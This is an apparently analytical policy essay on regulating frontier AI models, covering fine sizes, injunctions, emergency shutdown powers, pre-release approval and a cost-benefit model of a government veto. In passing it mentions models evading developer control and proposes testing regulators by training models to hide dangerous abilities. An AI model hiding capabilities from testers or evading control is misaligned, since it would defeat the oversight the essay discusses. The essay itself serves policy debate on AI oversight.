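Congress dealt with a similar gap in nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay for an accident to the insurance available. This helps victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't make the accident less severe, as Kierans and colleagues note. The United States therefore also licenses and inspects reactors. Liability is a useful addition to binding plans, especially for harms a company can afford to pay for, but a poor substitute for them where the damage could be catastrophic.

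### How large would a fine have to be?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

fine × chance of detection > gain from the breach

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that amount in under 11 minutes.

A developer's gain from breaking its plan is different from its revenue. For example, a plan might promise three weeks of outside testing before each release. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, or $13.7 million a day, and a fifth of that would be profit, skipping the tests would earn the company about $58 million. With a 50% chance of getting away with it, the fine would have to exceed $115 million to outweigh the expected gain.

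| Penalty for the three-week breach | Maximum | Average cost at a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| California, if a court counts each day separately | $21 million | $10.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $21 million | $10.5 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

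Only the European fine is large enough, and to impose it the European Commission would have to prove that the developer breached the Act, not just its own plan. Better detection wouldn't make the American fines sufficient, because raising the chance of being caught from 50% to 100% only doubles the average fine. A daily fine could eventually be large enough if courts treated the violation as continuing while the untested model stayed on sale. At $1 million a day, it would reach $115 million after 115 days.

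The fine in SB 53 is too small to deter a large developer by itself, so most of the pressure to follow a safety plan has to come from elsewhere. States could fix this by tying the maximum fine to revenue, as Europe does.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, has an advantage over a fixed fine because the penalty grows with what the company would gain by releasing early. If a judge delays a release by three weeks, the company loses whatever those three weeks were worth. SB 53 doesn't provide for injunctions over a broken plan, but the older laws that California is using against OpenAI do allow injunctions.

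Investors can impose much larger losses on a company than a state can. If a company worth $500 billion loses 1% of its value when a broken promise becomes public, its shareholders lose $5 billion. Shareholders in a listed company can also sue if it misled them about its safety work. Both depend on investors caring about the broken promise, and some might be pleased that the company launched early.

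A legal duty to follow the plan also puts more of the company's reputation with customers, regulators and its own staff at stake, because "the company broke the law" is a clearer accusation than "the company changed its mind". The duty gives staff a reason to object internally before anyone breaks the plan, since many people who would agree to bend a voluntary policy won't knowingly break a law.

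Private lawsuits could be the most expensive consequence of breaking a safety plan, although members of the public can't sue under SB 53 itself. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. Whether they would apply this to a broken safety plan is untested. If they did, a company that skipped a promised test and then caused a disaster could lose far more than $1 million, up to everything it owns.

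## Should a government be able to reject a plan or block a release?

A developer that breaks its safety plan risks a fine, but some proposals would let officials act earlier, by rejecting a weak plan or keeping a dangerous model off the market. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 90% on a biology test. Officials with the power to reject plans could make the company lower that threshold before it trained its next model. If they could block releases, they could stop a model that scored 85%, even though the company had followed its plan.

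None of the three state laws gives officials either power. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance. American proposals range from no power at all to a complete veto:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody | Taking part is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, outside assessors | Nobody | Assessors can only refer a danger to the Commerce Department |
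| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Proof of an imminent risk |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Substantial evidence of severe harm, present or imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| California's November 2026 report | State officials, at once | An emergency |
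| Approval before release | The regulator, by withholding approval | Nothing, because the developer has to prove its case |

### What became of the "FDA for AI"

Kevin Hassett suggested that the government might vet new AI models as the FDA vets drugs, but the idea lasted less than a month as White House policy. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration postponed a late-May signing of the order after inviting leading AI executives to attend. President Trump worried that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026). Neither the draft nor the version he signed on 2 June made review before release compulsory. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model, and the signed version gave it up to 30.

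The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, officials might have it from 1 September.

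The order also states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. A company can refuse to take part without a penalty, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that refusing may make it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. This only puts pressure on companies that want something from the government. According to Just Security's article, the order already contains the hard part of a compulsory system, a test with a threshold, and only political will is missing.

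On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* that there "will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. Three days earlier, the administration had lifted a licence requirement that had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### The Fable 5 ban

In mid-June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Customers' nationality is much harder to check than their location. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the department's use of export control law unprecedented because it restricted who could use a model rather than who could receive the technology behind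 it. The executive order's promise not to create a licence didn't prevent this restriction, because the promise covered only the order's own review scheme.

On 26 June the department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers can learn very little from that explanation about how to avoid similar controls.

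ARI went further in August, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but it named no models. In the well-documented Fable 5 case, the government forced a company to withdraw models it had already released. That case doesn't establish that officials regularly block models before release.

It shows that the United States can block a model without a law written for that purpose. Most of the proposals in Congress would therefore both limit an existing power and create a new one.

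### Assessors who can't say no

The FRONTIER Act would require "very large" developers to hire an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department and show it unredacted records. "Very large" developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The assessor would have to report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months (full text published by Lori Trahan's office, 2026).

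The assessor would judge whether a developer's plan and safeguards are adequate, which no state law requires anyone outside the company to do. Under the bill, they are adequate if they provide enough protection that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA applies a similar standard to drugs, but it can estimate benefits and risks from trial results, which an assessor would not have.

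The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls this kind of assessment "an independent crash test". A carmaker has to recall a car that fails a crash test, but an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, and only the Secretary could stop the AI model.

### Who has to persuade whom?

Anthropic's draft bill would leave that decision to a judge. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been circulating the draft in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model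 evading its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to make its case in a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

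The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for the models. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

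Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Those provisions would be useful in any bill, but they don't address Calvin's objection.

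ARI would let officials issue an emergency order immediately halting a model's development, internal use or release, without going to court first. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit.

The more important part of ARI's blueprint covers safety plans. A regulator would set minimum standards for them in five areas, from biological weapons to loss of control, and would penalise developers whose plans fell short. The regulator could raise the standards but never reduce the margin of safety they require. Every plan would have to specify when the company must stop, and if the regulator and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would halt until they settled it. The regulator could therefore stop a model for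 much longer than 72 hours without declaring an emergency.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days and a final one for 90, renewable if there was fresh evidence. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could still try to use other grounds to justify a ban like the one on Fable 5.

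### California's shutdown power

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would need tested procedures for switching off their models. The governor also backs a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. The state would write baseline safety standards, so a company could no longer satisfy the law by writing a weak plan.

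Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill based on the report, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), on 7 December. It would amend SB 53 to add evaluators who work inside the companies, stronger enforcement and an emergency shutdown power. It would also lower the computation threshold to 10^25 operations, matching Europe's.

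In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill as close to what SB 53 should have been, and reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. He also supports SB 27, a more drastic bill introduced the same day. It would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research, delay the use of new models in that research, and possibly cap how fast models may improve. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that self-improving AI may be less than a year away, and that this makes the risk worth taking.

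A proposed ballot initiative from early 2026 would go furthest towards letting California reject a safety plan. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (Attorney General of California, 2026) describes a new seven-member commission that would receive companies' plans. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could grant or revoke a certificate for each plan every year and, in limited circumstances, postpone an increase in a model's abilities. The plans would have to cover job losses as well as catastrophes, so a dispute about unemployment could delay a company's certificate even if its biological safeguards were excellent.

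### Full approval, and the comparison with aircraft

Under full approval, a developer couldn't release a model until a regulator agreed it was safe enough. This is what Geoffrey Hinton means by an FDA for AI. China already has a version of this system. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering most chatbots to the public. China's example shows that a government can set up such a system quickly. The assessment also covers political content, which shows that the system can serve purposes other than safety.

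At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed or misused. He recommended requiring new models to pass demanding safety tests before release.

Aircraft certification is in some ways a better model for AI than drug approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works with manufacturers while they design an aircraft, and approves significant changes later. If a design includes a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it.

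The FAA also accepts that tests alone can't prove an airliner safe. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving that directly would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. AI developers can't yet do this calculation, because they don't know the failure rates of a model's parts. Their safeguards also may not be independent, since a request that gets past a model's own safeguards may also get past a filter built from a similar model.

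Certification failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff would run the same risk, and it couldn't withdraw a model from use once the developer had published its weights.

### The case for a veto

A company that decides how much proof of safety its model needs has a financial interest in finding its own proof sufficient. OpenAI wrote its requirements for models with Critical cyber abilities after it had built one. Those requirements may be sound, but OpenAI chose them with an expensive model waiting to be released, and nobody outside the company had the authority to demand more.

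The other main argument is that some mistakes are permanent. Officials who wrongly hold a model back can allow its release once they learn more, but nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights or an epidemic that someone used the model to start. Delay can also do permanent harm, as the long argument over slow drug approvals shows. But that harm usually builds gradually and stops growing when the delay ends, whereas an epidemic can keep spreading after everyone has recognised the mistake.

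Emergency powers only partly meet these concerns, because officials need evidence of danger before they can use them. Frances Kelsey would have had to let thalidomide onto the market if she had needed substantial evidence of imminent harm to block it. ARI's and California's minimum standards would shift more of the burden of proof to developers, but only a requirement for approval before release would shift all of it.

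### Six objections

**There is no agreed test of whether a model is safe.** Just Security's article accepts that AI models are harder to test than drugs, but argues that hacking is an exception, because a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't. Congress could start with a veto for cyber risks and extend it as other tests improve. However, the NSA's test would measure a model's skill at finding flaws, which helps both attackers and the people trying to fix them, so a high score isn't enough to decide whether to release the model. Officials would also have to consider who will get access and how well the safeguards work.

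ARI expects that the government could maintain enough expertise, but probably not enough staff, to examine every developer continuously. As a rough guide to the staff needed, METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work to answer one question about one company. If five developers each released four models a year, and each model needed a study of that size in all five of ARI's risk areas, the regulator would need about 60 full-time examiners. Finishing each study within 30 days would take a team of six or seven instead of two or three.

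An agency of sixty people would be small, so the main difficulty is hiring people whom AI companies can pay far more. ARI proposes special hiring and pay powers, and fees like those that sped up drug reviews in the 1990s are another option. Congress would also have to decide what happens if the staff don't finish a review in time. If models were approved by default after a set period, as drugs were after 60 days under the 1938 drug law, any model that an overworked regulator didn't review in time would be approved.

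**Delay would keep useful models from people who need them.** The Fable 5 ban cut off the NSA, which had been using Mythos 5, and many companies trying to protect their networks, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, complained that the controls restricted only organizations that "desperately need to test their systems". Releasing a model in stages would avoid much of this harm. The Commerce Department did this when it restored Mythos 5 to about 100 organizations first. However, a small hospital is less likely to be on such a list than a big bank, even though it also needs protection from attacks.

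The wait could also be long compared with the time between model releases. The FDA takes six to ten months to review a drug. If a review of that length had started when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it would have ended after the company released Mythos 5.2 in November.

**Officials could punish companies they dislike.** The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, pointed out that the administration had forced Anthropic's models offline without a public explanation. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who warned that more orders like that would make companies "slow-walk new models". Hashim interprets Anthropic's draft bill as an attempt to protect the company from a capricious government.

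After June, I can't treat this danger as remote, and a general promise of fairness won't remove it. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would help, but the time limits matter too. The Fable 5 controls lasted less than three weeks. An equally unexplained order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days unless the company won a hearing sooner. ARI's blueprint would require the government to go to court within 72 hours, and Anthropic's draft would require it to win in court before acting. Each safeguard against abuse would also slow the response to a real emergency.

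**The biggest companies could write the rules.** Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published blueprints for federal legislation. One leading developer published its blueprint the day after Trump signed the executive order (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The blueprint proposed a stronger federal testing centre and a national version of the state laws that would override them. The bills would exempt small companies, which answers the usual complaint that regulation crushes start-ups, but a rich developer could still use the rules against a slightly poorer one. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard can prompt the regulator to require it of everyone. This would improve safety if the safeguard works, but the leading company could also use it to raise its rivals' costs. The regulator would need its own evidence that each new requirement reduces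 risk.

**Foreign developers wouldn't have to obey a veto.** Nextgov reports that Chinese open models were beginning to match the cyber skills of the big American companies' models. An American veto can't prevent that, but it can give people time to prepare. If foreign models are six months behind, holding an American model for one month would let banks and hospitals fix the flaws it finds before foreign models catch up. Holding it for a year would give up the lead and protect nobody. The objection is strong against long reviews but fairly weak against short ones.

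### Where the two sides part

Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose developers build 100 models, one of which would cause $200 billion of damage if released. A regulator has a 60% chance of catching that model, which prevents $120 billion of damage on average. The regulator also wrongly blocks 10% of the 99 safe models, and each wrongful block costs the company and the public $5 billion. Waiting for a routine review costs $400 million per model.

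| Assumption | Damage prevented | Cost of wrongful blocks | Cost of waiting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $120 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion | Gain of $30 billion |
| The regulator catches 30% of dangerous models | $60 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion | Loss of $30 billion |
| Each wrongful block costs $10 billion | $120 billion | $99 billion | $40 billion | Loss of $19 billion |
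| The regulator wrongly blocks 20% of safe models | $120 billion | $99 billion | $40 billion | Loss of $19 billion |

Changing any one of these assumptions makes the veto do more harm than good. Halving the damage from the dangerous model would do the same, while doubling it would make the veto worthwhile in every row. People who expect a catastrophe that would cost trillions can support a veto even if they think the tests are poor and the officials mediocre. Much of the argument about regulation is about how likely and how large that catastrophe is.

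The regulator's success rate is the easiest of these numbers to measure. Researchers could train some models to hide a dangerous ability, mix them with harmless ones, and ask the regulator's testers to find them. In the example, the veto breaks even when testers catch 45% of dangerous models. If they found 12 out of 20 in the trial, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so the trial wouldn't show whether it was above 45%. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take nearly 100 planted models. Even then, a danger that researchers planted might be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

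The cost of a wrongful delay depends mostly on how much it harms people outside the company. Under the earlier assumptions, a three-month delay would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue about $1.2 billion in sales, so customers and the public would bear most of a $5 billion loss. The executive order's trusted partners could provide evidence of that loss. If more hospitals and banks qualified for early access than the government could accept, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare how quickly those chosen and those not chosen fixed their software and how often attackers broke in. Without a lottery, the comparison would be less useful, because the government would probably choose organisations that already had good security.

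It is easier to test whether officials deserve this power once they have it. Outsiders could then check whether officials' orders follow the advice of their technical staff, whether companies with similar test results get similar treatment, and how often courts overturn the orders. The FRONTIER Act would require a stated basis for each order and reports to Congress twice a year. Nobody can make those comparisons for the Fable 5 ban, because the Commerce Department didn't publish the evidence behind it.
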